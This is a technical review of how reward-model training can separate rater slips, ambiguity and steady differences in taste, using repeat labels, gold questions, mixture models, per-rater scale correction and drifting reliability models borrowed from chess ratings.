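Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened that correlation, and using half of them gave almost the full benefit. In a simulation with known true values, the model with anchors recovered both the mean and the variance, while models trained only on preferences did not.

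The experiments on real data are weaker evidence that the method measures human disagreement. The gains are large on RewardBench but about one point or less on human votes, as expected if the anchors mainly added the judge's assessment of quality. None of the baselines in the main comparison had this information. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same scores would show how much of the gain comes from the extra information and how much from the variance.

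The proof also needs the share of judgments above each threshold, and those judgments must have the same source of variation as the votes. Skywork gives each text a single score, so every anchor is a fixed yes or no. The variance that best fits these labels measures the new reward model's error in predicting Skywork's score. A response that divides people can get the same anchors as one that everybody likes moderately. The human votes still influence the variance during training, but the anchors add no information about why people disagree.

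Anchors from another model therefore fix the scale but also add that model's judgment of quality, including its systematic errors. Anchors from several people would match the proof better, but they would reintroduce differences in how severely raters judge, which cancel in comparisons. If raters' thresholds vary with standard deviation h, the fitted s becomes √(s² + h²), which overstates the variation that affects votes. Even a correct s would combine raters' mistakes with differences in their taste.

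### Three explanations for seven votes in ten

The same problem arises without any rewards in the example of seven votes for A and three for B. Even if unlimited further votes confirmed a share of exactly 70 percent, a steady split among raters, slips by raters and a near tie between A and B would all remain possible explanations.

| Explanation | A rater's second vote matches the first | Errors by the same raters on clear pairs |
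|---|---|---|
| Steady split: 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 100% | about 2% |
| Slips: everyone prefers A but errs 30% of the time | 58% | 30% |
| Near tie: everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 58% | about 2% |

The 58 percent chance of repeating a choice is the chance of choosing A twice plus the chance of choosing B twice, or 0.7² + 0.3². Under either slips or a near tie, if six raters repeated the comparison, at least one would change their answer 96 percent of the time. Under a perfectly steady split, none would. Real groups probably fall between these extremes.

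Clear pairs distinguish slips from a near tie. If the ten raters each judge ten pairs with a margin of 4, they should make about 30 errors in total if they are careless, and about 2 if they are careful and the disputed pair is a near tie. This test does not require a fixed scale because it measures only how clear the disputed pair is relative to the clear ones, which is what the developer needs to know. It assumes that raters take similar care on both, but someone who always notices a response in the wrong language may still miss a wrong dose.

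*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out the full range of explanations that fit a set of anonymous votes. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, a 70 percent share for A has a mean of 0.4. Let τ (not a threshold here) be the variance between raters' own long-run averages, and let α be the share of judgments in which the rater has no preference but has to choose. The paper proves that any combination with α ≤ 0.6 and τ + α ≤ 0.84 is compatible with the votes. At one extreme, τ is 0.84 and each rater always votes the same way. At another, raters have no preference in 60 percent of judgments and choose A or B with equal probability.

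Therefore, no test based on anonymous votes can reliably choose between two such explanations. Any such test will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Repeat labels determine τ, and a "no preference" button determines α.

Even both together do not resolve the running example. The paper's model treats the mean vote as the group's preference and slips as part of the randomness within each rater. It therefore leaves out the bias that slips cause, and clear pairs are still needed to detect that bias.

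Classifying a single comparison also takes a lot of data. The paper's simulation uses 512 ordinary votes per comparison, plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 votes with the extra button. For the differences in that simulation, the paper's formula guarantees a correct classification with 95 percent confidence only after about 36,000 ordinary votes and 9,000 repeat pairs. This is a worst-case bound, but no preference dataset has close to that many per comparison. Repeats are more practical for estimating the average amount of steady disagreement across many comparisons.

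### Why single labels mix taste with error

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this reasoning to a whole dataset. It divides each measurement into parts:

label = overall average + comparison effect + rater effect + interaction + error

If a label is 1 when the rater chooses the first response and 0 when they choose the second, the comparison effect reflects how popular the first response is. The rater effect is a person's general tendency to choose whichever response comes first. The interaction is that person's taste in that particular comparison, such as a liking for the shorter necklace answer. The error is whatever would change if the same person judged the same comparison again.

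Suppose every rater labels every comparison once. Averaging over raters estimates the comparison effects, and averaging over comparisons estimates the rater effects. The rest of each label is the interaction between rater and comparison plus the error, and a single label is not enough to separate them. Adding raters or comparisons does not help, because each new label has a different interaction and error. The data therefore determine only the sum of the interaction and error variances.

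With a second label, everything except the error cancels when one subtracts the two:

label 1 − label 2 = error 1 − error 2

The error variance is half the average squared difference between a rater's repeated labels of the same comparison. For labels of 0 and 1, this is half the share of repeats that disagree. In the running example, the total variance within the comparison is 0.21. If 42 percent of repeats disagree, the error variance is also 0.21, so stable differences between raters account for none of the total. If 20 percent disagree, the error variance is 0.10 and stable differences account for the other 0.11.

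The subtraction works only if the second judgment is independent of the first. Suppose raters judging a near tie remember their earlier answer half the time and repeat it. Agreement between their first and second answers rises from 58 to 79 percent, and half the variance looks like steady disagreement although there is none. A long gap between the two labels reduces this problem, but gives raters more time to change their standards.

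Even if raters label each comparison only once, their labels can reveal tastes that follow a pattern. If a rater chooses the shorter response in 45 of 50 comparisons, a model with a length preference for each rater will detect that taste. Only the part of the rater-item interaction that is peculiar to one comparison cannot be separated from error. The tastes a model can detect therefore depend on the patterns its developer included.

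### Gold questions

Gold questions are comparisons with known answers that a developer mixes in with the ordinary ones. They supply the clear pairs that make it possible to distinguish a rater's slips from a near tie. They also determine the sign of the rater's reliability, which must be positive if the rater usually gets them right.

Gold questions also help resolve an ambiguity about individual raters. A rater with γ = −1 has the same voting probabilities as a careful person whose tastes are the exact opposite of the majority's. If the gold questions concern facts, a rater who has confused the two buttons will fail them, while one with unusual tastes will pass.

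Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. People's tastes vary so much that an unusual answer to an ordinary comparison is weak evidence of low effort. If a rater answers carefully 80 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, a question on which careful raters agree 98 percent of the time carries about 13 times as much Fisher information about how often the rater is careful as one on which they agree 70 percent of the time.

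That calculation assumes that errors persist on easy pairs. If errors instead become rarer as the margin grows, a question can be too easy to be informative about the rater. For a rater with γ = 0.8, the information about γ is greatest at a margin of about 3 and more than 80 percent lower at a margin of 8, where raters who miss finer differences also tend to answer correctly. A set of gold questions of varied difficulty is therefore safer than a set of only obvious pairs.

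Gold questions, whose answers are known in advance, need to be formatted like the ordinary questions because raters who recognise a test can take more care over it. In experiments on the survey platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that their gold questions revealed workers' behaviour better than traditional attention checks. They used a reward model to help choose the questions. This is inexpensive but partly circular, because a gold question based on one of the model's mistakes would penalise the raters who noticed it. Basing the questions on facts from an independent source avoids this problem.

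The designs determine different things:

| Design | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per comparison | Average votes on comparisons with similar features | Individual reliability, and the reasons for disagreement |
| Overlapping raters with many labels each | Relative reliabilities, and tastes that recur across comparisons | Overall scale and sign, and whether a one-off dissent was a slip |
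| Repeat labels | Stable differences between raters, separately from variation within a rater | Whether inconsistency comes from carelessness or a close pair |
| Gold questions | The sign of each reliability, and error rates on clear pairs | Errors on pairs that are hard to check |
| Two anchors per response | Mean and variance, in units that the thresholds set | Whether the variance comes from slips or from values |

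The first two rows assume that responses share features or appear more than once. A project can use the more expensive designs on only part of its data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* suggests collecting ordinary votes for most of the data and repeats on a smaller calibration subset, and a project could add gold questions in the same way.

### When raters come in types

Some models assume that raters belong to a few types with different rewards, instead of treating each person separately. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* when votes can reveal those types. They model a rater's reward for a response as the weighted sum β·ψ, where ψ contains measurable features of the response, such as length or formality, and the weights β vary across raters. They aim to recover the distribution of β from an unlimited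 number of raters, each of whom chooses once between two responses.

A single counterexample shows that this is impossible in general. Let half the raters have weights β and the other half −β. If d is the difference between the features of A and B, A's share of the votes is

0.5 × σ(β·d) + 0.5 × σ(−β·d) = 0.5

because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). The result is 0.5 for every pair and every β. A population passionately divided over length produces the same votes as one that is indifferent to it.

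The same algebra applies to uneven splits. If 70 percent of raters have weights β and 30 percent have −β, A's share is 0.7 × σ(β·d) + 0.3 × σ(−β·d). Crowd-BT gives the same formula for raters who all have weights β but report the opposite of their preference 30 percent of the time. Anonymous votes are therefore not enough to distinguish a steady split from slips, even when they cover every possible comparison.

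Chidambaram and colleagues remedy this by letting each rater choose from three responses. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with features of −1, 0 and 1. If half the raters have a weight of 4 and half have −4, the short and long responses each get 49 percent of the votes and the medium one gets 2 percent. If the raters were all indifferent, each response would get a third of the votes.

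A theorem from economics shows that one choice per rater from three or more options is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, under certain conditions. The choices must follow the logistic formula, the weights must be independent of which responses a rater sees and must not have too many extreme values, and the features must vary in every direction around zero. But with only one choice per rater, we cannot tell whether a rater's weights stay the same from one choice to the next, because a population in which everyone drew new weights before each choice would produce the same votes. The stability of the types is therefore an assumption, and testing it requires at least two choices from the same rater.

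Estimation can be hard even when the data contain enough information in principle. In one experiment, the researchers simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. They trained a separate language model for each type that their algorithm found. When users chose between two options, the best models for the two opposite personalities predicted their preferences correctly 51.5 and 55.0 percent of the time. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4 percent. Models trained on a large amount of data with known personalities reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent.

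Collecting many ordinary comparisons from each rater also works, provided the comparisons differ in enough ways. More features require more comparisons, so a reward model that represents each response with 4,000 numbers would need at least 4,000 varied comparisons per person. Chidambaram and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for large models. A developer who restricts the types to a few readable features, such as length and formality, needs far fewer comparisons but will miss differences in anything else.

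Stronger assumptions can make pairwise votes sufficient. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry types is identifiable for almost all parameter values if there are at least five items and the vote share for every pair is known. The exceptions include two types with exactly opposite preferences, whatever the proportion of each. Actual groups are seldom exact opposites, but the theorem does not establish how many votes are needed to separate groups that are nearly opposite. Preference datasets also rarely contain five responses to one prompt with votes on all ten pairs.

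As in the Pell Grant case, a developer who cannot identify the types may favour the wrong response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of users slightly prefer response B, with a reward of 1, to response A, with a reward of 0.5. The other 10 percent also give A 0.5, but they find B offensive and give it −10. B wins 56 percent of the votes, although its average reward is −0.1 and A's is 0.5. B would also win 56 percent if all users preferred it by a margin of 0.24, but in that case it would be the better choice.

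## What repeat labels show about slips and steady disagreement

A dissenting vote is evidence of steady disagreement only if the rater would cast it again. Repeat labels test this directly, but few projects collect them. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported intra-rater agreement, the rate at which people give the same label to the same item twice. In most of the papers that stated the time between the two labels, raters gave both in one session, when they could still remember their first answer.

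### How often people repeat their own labels

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that how consistently raters label the same item helps explain why they disagree with each other. If raters disagree but each gives the item the same label again, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless.

To test this, the researchers took 50 texts from each of four labelling tasks, choosing texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled all of them twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own labels 74.2 percent of the time, and the most consistent worker did so 81.5 percent of the time. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports almost the same result for hate speech. In that study, 22 people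 who had passed every attention check repeated 74.5 percent of their labels after two to eight weeks.

If raters' slips are independent, the first column exceeds the second because of stable differences. The last column divides that excess by the first column to give a rough estimate of the share of disagreement that is steady.

| Task | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with themselves | Steady share of disagreement |
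|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 19% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 34% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 18% |
| Is the text hateful? (second study) | 35.8% | 25.5% | 29% |

On these texts, most disagreement between people is no greater than each person's disagreement with themselves across repeat labels. This is a reason to be cautious about Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement in preference data reflects individual taste, since they had no repeat labels to check it. But the tasks are different, the texts were unusually contentious, and people who contradict themselves on an ambiguous text are not necessarily careless. The largest share of steady disagreement was also in a linguistic task that researchers usually regard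 as objective.

One rater in the hate speech study repeated only 20 percent of their labels. Random guessing between two labels would repeat about 50 percent, so this rater probably reversed the answers in one of the two rounds. Majority votes were much steadier than individual raters' labels, with 88.4 percent staying the same, because some of the individual changes cancelled out.

Repeat labels explained individual items less well than Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped. Two researchers classified each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but these categories had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. The test was weak because the two researchers often disagreed about the categories, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, and because with 16 raters, chance alone moves an item's repeat rate by about 11 percentage points.

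### Repeating a choice between two responses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response for 51 pairs (68 percent).

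Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (74 percent) and 17 of the 29 they had first marked "slightly better" (59 percent). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, although with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. Not all of the other 24 choices were reversals, because a second answer of "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat.

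Rater inconsistency also limits how well any reward model can predict a single vote. Suppose, for simplicity, that every failure to repeat was a reversal. If all the "much better" pairs were equally clear, a 74 percent repeat rate would mean raters pick their usual favourite 85 percent of the time. If some choices were fixed and the rest were coin flips, the figure would be 74 percent. Even a perfect model of each rater's tendencies would therefore predict only 74 to 85 percent of these votes correctly. The paper's reward model reached 72.8 percent accuracy on pairs of this kind, so it may have less room for improvement than its error rate suggests.

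Because slight preferences had a low repeat rate, the researchers trained and tested that model only on "much better" choices, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a preferred response. This makes the labels more consistent but removes the close pairs. When a person keeps changing their mind between two similar responses, that is good evidence that the margin is small, and a reward model needs such evidence to avoid overestimating such margins.

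A more specific question can produce steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of paired responses on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, none changed their rating by more than one point. Yet for similarity of meaning, the correlation between raters was only 0.45, which suggests steady disagreement.

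### Different scores for identical responses

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) argue that many of the answers used in RLHF do not express preferences. They start from a 1964 study of political surveys, which found that people who answered the same question at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two existing datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people talked with language models and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A program found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

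These rates are not repeat-label error rates. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses, so in some of the others the rater may have liked one response more. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 55 percent in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They read each pair and assigned it a likely cause.

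| Assigned cause | Pairs | Example and scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
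| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The examples make it unlikely that every score in PRISM measures a settled preference. They do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected these pairs for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the selected pairs, not of all ratings.

The causes are also uncertain. The researchers put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, in the first category because they could think of no preference anyone might hold about them. But a rater may give a greeting 50 one day for being unremarkable and 100 the next for having nothing wrong with it. This change in how they use the scale would not affect a choice between two greetings. The matching also left out the rest of the conversation, which could make the same short reply more or less suitable.

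### Wording and harm ratings

Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed the scores. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent requests. On those three, 71 percent of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

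Some of these gaps would probably have appeared even with identical wording, but the study had no exact repeats, so it could not measure how many. The average scores are better evidence for an effect of wording, because random changes mostly cancel in an average. One version of the reactor request averaged 80 and the other 65, though this result still depends on one researcher's judgment that the two requests were equivalent. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, the averages were equal and only 5 percent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

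Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive, rather than adding symmetrical noise.

However, this analysis measures consistency in a different way. It groups prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates

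inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for a random set of that rater's scores

A high ratio need not mean that a rater is unstable. Take two raters who would each give exactly the same scores if asked again:

| Rater | Scores on three prompts about weapons | Scores on three prompts about privacy | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100 | 5, 10, 15 | 0.01 |
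| Permissive | 20, 50, 80 | 5, 10, 15 | 1.06 |

The permissive rater looks about as inconsistent as someone scoring at random, but only because they distinguish between mild and serious requests about weapons. A rater who considers the whole theme dangerous looks very consistent. The measure can therefore make permissive raters seem less consistent even when nobody's judgment changes.

The number of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. Some prompts are so close to the dividing line that almost any change of raters would alter the verdict, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if the halves were chosen at random. Harm verdicts do depend on who is asked, but this result does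 not show that the removed raters were wrong.

### Why consistent raters disagree

Suppose a user writes that their father has just died and asks what paperwork they need to complete. One response is a clear checklist. The other offers condolences, covers the two urgent forms and suggests leaving the rest for later. Two careful raters prefer different responses, and each makes the same choice again a month later.

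Two raters who consistently disagree may have different values, with one caring more about completeness and the other more about kindness, or they may have read the instructions differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so repeat labels do not reveal whether raters differ in their values or in how they read the instructions.

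A developer could adapt the language model to each user if the raters have different values, but should rewrite the question if they read it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same criterion differently. A simpler check is to define "helpful" precisely and ask the same raters again. If they now agree, they had probably interpreted the word differently.

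### How a careful minority gets a low reliability

A model that assumes one true ranking cannot represent steady differences in taste between raters. Dawid and Skene's model therefore assigns lower reliability to careful raters with unusual tastes, as does a preference model that gives each rater a reliability γ but uses the same rewards for everyone.

Suppose most raters prefer longer responses and a minority prefers shorter ones. Each rater judges 100 pairs. In 60 of them, one response contains an error and both groups prefer the one without it. In the other 40, the responses differ only in length. All raters are equally careful, each following their own preference 90 percent of the time.

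If the fitted rewards reflect the majority's ranking, a majority rater agrees with them on 90 pairs. A minority rater agrees on 54 of the 60 pairs with an error but only 4 of the 40 that differ in length, or 58 in all. With every margin at 2.2, where a rater with γ = 1 is right 90 percent of the time, the estimate for the minority rater is

γ = ln(0.58/0.42) / 2.2 = 0.15

| Rater | Agrees with the fitted ranking | Estimated γ | Repeats their own choice |
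|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 1 | 82% |
| Minority, length decides 40 pairs | 58% | 0.15 | 82% |
| Minority, length decides 60 pairs | 42% | −0.15 | 82% |
| Guesses every time | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The low estimate affects every pair the minority rater judges, even pairs with an error, which they judge as well as anyone. Their vote on such a pair should multiply the odds by 9, but with γ = 0.15 it multiplies them by only 1.4. If length decides 60 of the 100 pairs, the estimate becomes negative and the model counts this rater's correct votes as evidence for the wrong response.

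The other rater models have the same problem. If we ignore the priors, 40 length pairs would lead Crowd-BT to estimate that the minority rater reports the reverse of their preference 40 percent of the time, and BBQ to estimate that they choose at random 80 percent of the time. A developer who removed raters with low scores would lose careful people along with careless ones, and the remaining votes would look more unanimous than they should.

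A few repeat labels per rater are enough to tell the minority rater from the guesser. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater, with at least 20 other items between the first judgment and the second. With 20 repeats, a rule that accepts anyone who matches their earlier choice at least 14 times would reject about 5 percent of the steady raters in the table and accept about 6 percent of the guessers. The developer should also swap the positions of the responses on the repeat, because a person who always clicks on the left would otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

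### Models with more than one ranking

Another remedy is to stop assuming that everyone has the same ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in their 2023 work on hidden context, which showed how a standard reward model merges different people's preferences into one ranking. Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The range should be wider for a response that some people love and others hate than for one that everybody finds acceptable.

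They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The standard procedure combines both sets of votes without recording which instruction each rater had. The distributional model detected the conflict from the votes alone. Penalising responses with a wide range also made the model much less likely to prefer harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training.

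The range does not show why the scores vary. Hidden context includes momentary errors, and the model receives no rater identities, so careless votes can widen a range just as differences in values can.

*NUTMEG* (2025) accounts for both causes by giving each group of raters its own correct label and estimating how often each rater answers at random. In the example above, a minority rater would be compared with their own group, agree with its ranking 90 percent of the time, and get a normal reliability estimate. But the developer has to know the groups beforehand, and the model assumes that each group agrees internally, so someone with unusual tastes for their group still gets a low reliability estimate.

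Cucco and colleagues modelled ten people's judgments of racism and inferred two groups of raters from the labels themselves. The groups disagreed most about politically charged comments. The raters had similar backgrounds, so demographic categories might have missed the division. However, the model assumes every judgment is genuine. The researchers suggest adding one parameter for random positive labels and another for obvious cases that a tired rater misses. Each person also labelled every comment, whereas preference datasets usually have far less overlap.

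### Correcting each rater's use of the scale

Some apparent disagreement concerns only the numbers. One person gives a decent response 60 out of 100 and another gives it 80, although they would choose the same response in any comparison. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. PEBS assumes that rater j's score s depends on the model's reward r through a straight line:

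s = α_j r + β_j + error

The offset β_j measures how generous the rater is, and the slope α_j how far their score moves when the reward rises by one. Fitting a separate line to each rater works badly when the rater has given only a few scores. PEBS therefore uses empirical Bayes shrinkage, which estimates a prior from all the raters and pulls each person's estimate towards the average:

1. Fit a line to each rater's scores, and calculate the sampling variance V_j of the estimated slope. V_j is larger for raters with fewer scores.
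2. Estimate how much the true slopes vary between raters. This variance, τ², is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average V_j, or zero if the result is negative.
3. Calculate the weight ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j).
4. Set the corrected slope to ω_j × (rater's own slope) + (1 − ω_j) × (average slope).
5. Do the same for the offset.

Suppose the average offset is 60, a generous rater's own estimate is 80, and the variance τ² of the offsets is 100. If the rater has given five scores and V_j is also 100, the weight is 0.5 and the corrected offset is 70. With 45 scores, V_j falls to about 11, the weight rises to 0.9 and the corrected offset is 78.

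Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting scores left out of the fit. Fitting a single line to all raters gave a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line to each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, 8.58 percent below the single line. Most of the gain came from estimating how generous each rater was, since correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46 percent and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74 percent. PEBS predicted better than the single line once a rater had given about five scores.

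PEBS cannot change which of two responses the model predicts a rater will prefer. The difference between the corrected scores is

(α_j r_A + β_j) − (α_j r_B + β_j) = α_j (r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels, and a positive slope doesn't change the sign of the difference. Only one rater had a negative corrected slope, and it was close to zero, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34 percent with and without the correction.

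The method therefore helps when the size of a score matters, as in predicting ratings or judging how strong a preference is. It does not help a minority that ranks the responses differently, because everyone with a positive slope gets the same ranking. A rater with the opposite ranking needs a negative slope, but shrinkage pulls that slope towards the positive average, most strongly when the rater has given few scores. Raj reports that PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1 percent of raters and recommends checking its effect on minorities. On MultiPref, where raters choose from ordered categories, PEBS reduced error by only 0.47 percent.

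### Whether a richer noise model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the causes of inconsistency require different remedies. They are answering the objection that researchers already have suitable tools, since a Bradley–Terry model with extra parameters for raters and items could, in principle, fit any regular pattern in raters' mistakes. In their view, a developer should discard an answer from someone with no preference, rewrite a question that raters misunderstand, and preserve a real difference in values. A single reliability parameter gives all these raters less influence, which is the right remedy only for those with no preference.

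That argument is convincing against models with one reliability per rater, but less so against models that use repeat labels or allow several rankings. They also reply that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive harm ratings, but this argument is weaker. The evidence for that lean comes from the variance ratio, which can make fine distinctions look like instability. Statisticians have also had models of one-sided errors since Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses such matrices to represent raters who are consistently strict or lenient when they evaluate AI systems.

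Suppose a lenient rater recognises 60 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. A verdict of "harmful" from this rater multiplies the odds of harm by 12 (0.60/0.05). A verdict of "harmless" divides them by only 2.4 (0.95/0.40). The model can therefore give less weight to the rater's "harmless" verdicts, which leniency makes less informative.

The Bayesian model has to learn which raters are lenient from the same votes it uses to estimate harm. It usually treats the majority's standard as correct, so lenient raters in a mostly strict group appear to miss harm, and strict raters in a mostly lenient group appear to raise false alarms. Repeat labels do not settle which group is right, because both may give the same answers again. The developer needs an outside standard, such as expert verdicts on some of the prompts, or has to decide whose standard the language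 model should follow.

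## Raters whose judgment changes over time

The rater models described so far give each person one reliability for a whole project, but people tire during a session, get better with practice and change their standards over weeks. The designers of chess ratings faced the same problem with players who improve or decline. Their solutions also apply to raters, but preference data is more complicated because the responses being rated often change during the project too.

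### Ratings for players who improve or decline

Glicko assumes that a player's ability may have moved since the last rating period, so it widens the ratings deviation RD before using new results:

RD_new = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

The constant c sets how fast old evidence loses its value. With c = 35 and monthly periods, a player with an RD of 50 starts the next month at 61. After about eight years without a game, the RD is back at 350, the same as a new player's.

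TrueSkill describes the change itself. A player's skill at step t is the skill at the previous step plus a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, which makes skill a random walk. Before each game, the system therefore updates

σ² to σ² + τ²

The added variance stops σ from shrinking to zero, so new results always have some effect on the rating.

Both rules assume that skill changes at a steady pace. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) points out that a fixed variance does not allow for sudden changes. Glickman's later Glicko-boost system partly fixes this. If a player's results in a month are more than 1.96 standard deviations better than expected, the system raises the player's RD and rates the month again. In Glickman's worked example, a player rated 2075 has an exceptional tournament, and the boost raises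 the RD from 120 to 153 and the post-tournament rating from 2265 to 2330. The rule applies only to unexpectedly good results, but a system for raters would mainly need to catch unexpectedly bad ones.

### Filtering and smoothing

Glicko and TrueSkill are filters, meaning they estimate a player's current skill from past games only. A smoother estimates skill on a given date from the whole record, including later games. If A beats an unknown player B, who then defeats a series of masters, A's win was more impressive than it looked. A smoother raises A's earlier rating to reflect this, while a filter leaves it unchanged.

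Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, turned TrueSkill into a smoother. Their algorithm runs forward through the years and then backward, and repeats both passes until the estimates settle. At each date it has one estimate from the games up to then, with mean m₁ and variance v₁, and another from later games, with mean m₂ and variance v₂. It combines them in proportion to their precision:

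smoothed mean = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

smoothed variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The researchers applied this to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. The uncertainty about Bobby Fischer's skill grows after 1972, when he stopped playing, and narrows again towards his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky. They also tested different values of τ, and the data were most probable under a yearly drift of 60 points. The data were less probable when the model assumed that skill was constant for life or unrelated from one year to the next.

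Whole-History Rating, by Coulom, applies the same idea to the Bradley–Terry model. It looks for the rating histories of all players that together maximise

Σ log P(result of each game) − Σ (r_t − r_(t−1))² / (2τ²)

The first sum rewards ratings that fit the results, and the second penalises ratings that change abruptly. Coulom reports that the method predicts better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, and that adding a game takes less than a thousandth of a second.

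### A reliability that can drift

In preference data, the responses stay the same once written and the judges change, so the random walk belongs to the rater's reliability:

P(rater s prefers A to B at step t) = σ(γ_(s,t) Δ)

γ_(s,t) = γ_(s,t−1) + a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

When τ = 0, the model reduces to the scaled model with one reliability per rater. If τ is very large, each vote provides almost no information about the rater's reliability on the next. Most raters cast too few votes for a developer to estimate τ separately for each of them, so the developer would normally fit one value for everybody. A tired rater may recover overnight, so the model should also allow a larger step between sessions than within them.

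If the margins are known, a filter for this model looks much like Glicko. Let v be the current variance of the estimate of γ, Δ the size of the margin, y = 1 if the rater chose the better response and 0 otherwise, and p = σ(γΔ).

1. Add the drift: v becomes v + τ².
2. Add the information from the vote: 1/v becomes 1/v + Δ²p(1 − p).
3. Move the estimate in proportion to the surprise: γ becomes γ + vΔ(y − p).

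Suppose a rater judges 200 pairs in one session, each with a margin of 2. For the first 100 pairs, γ is 1 and the rater picks the better response 88 percent of the time. Then they lose concentration, γ falls to 0.25, and they pick the better response 62 percent of the time. The next table gives approximate average estimates for such a rater, assuming that τ = 0.05 and that the model has already learned the rater's early reliability.

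| Pair | True γ | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

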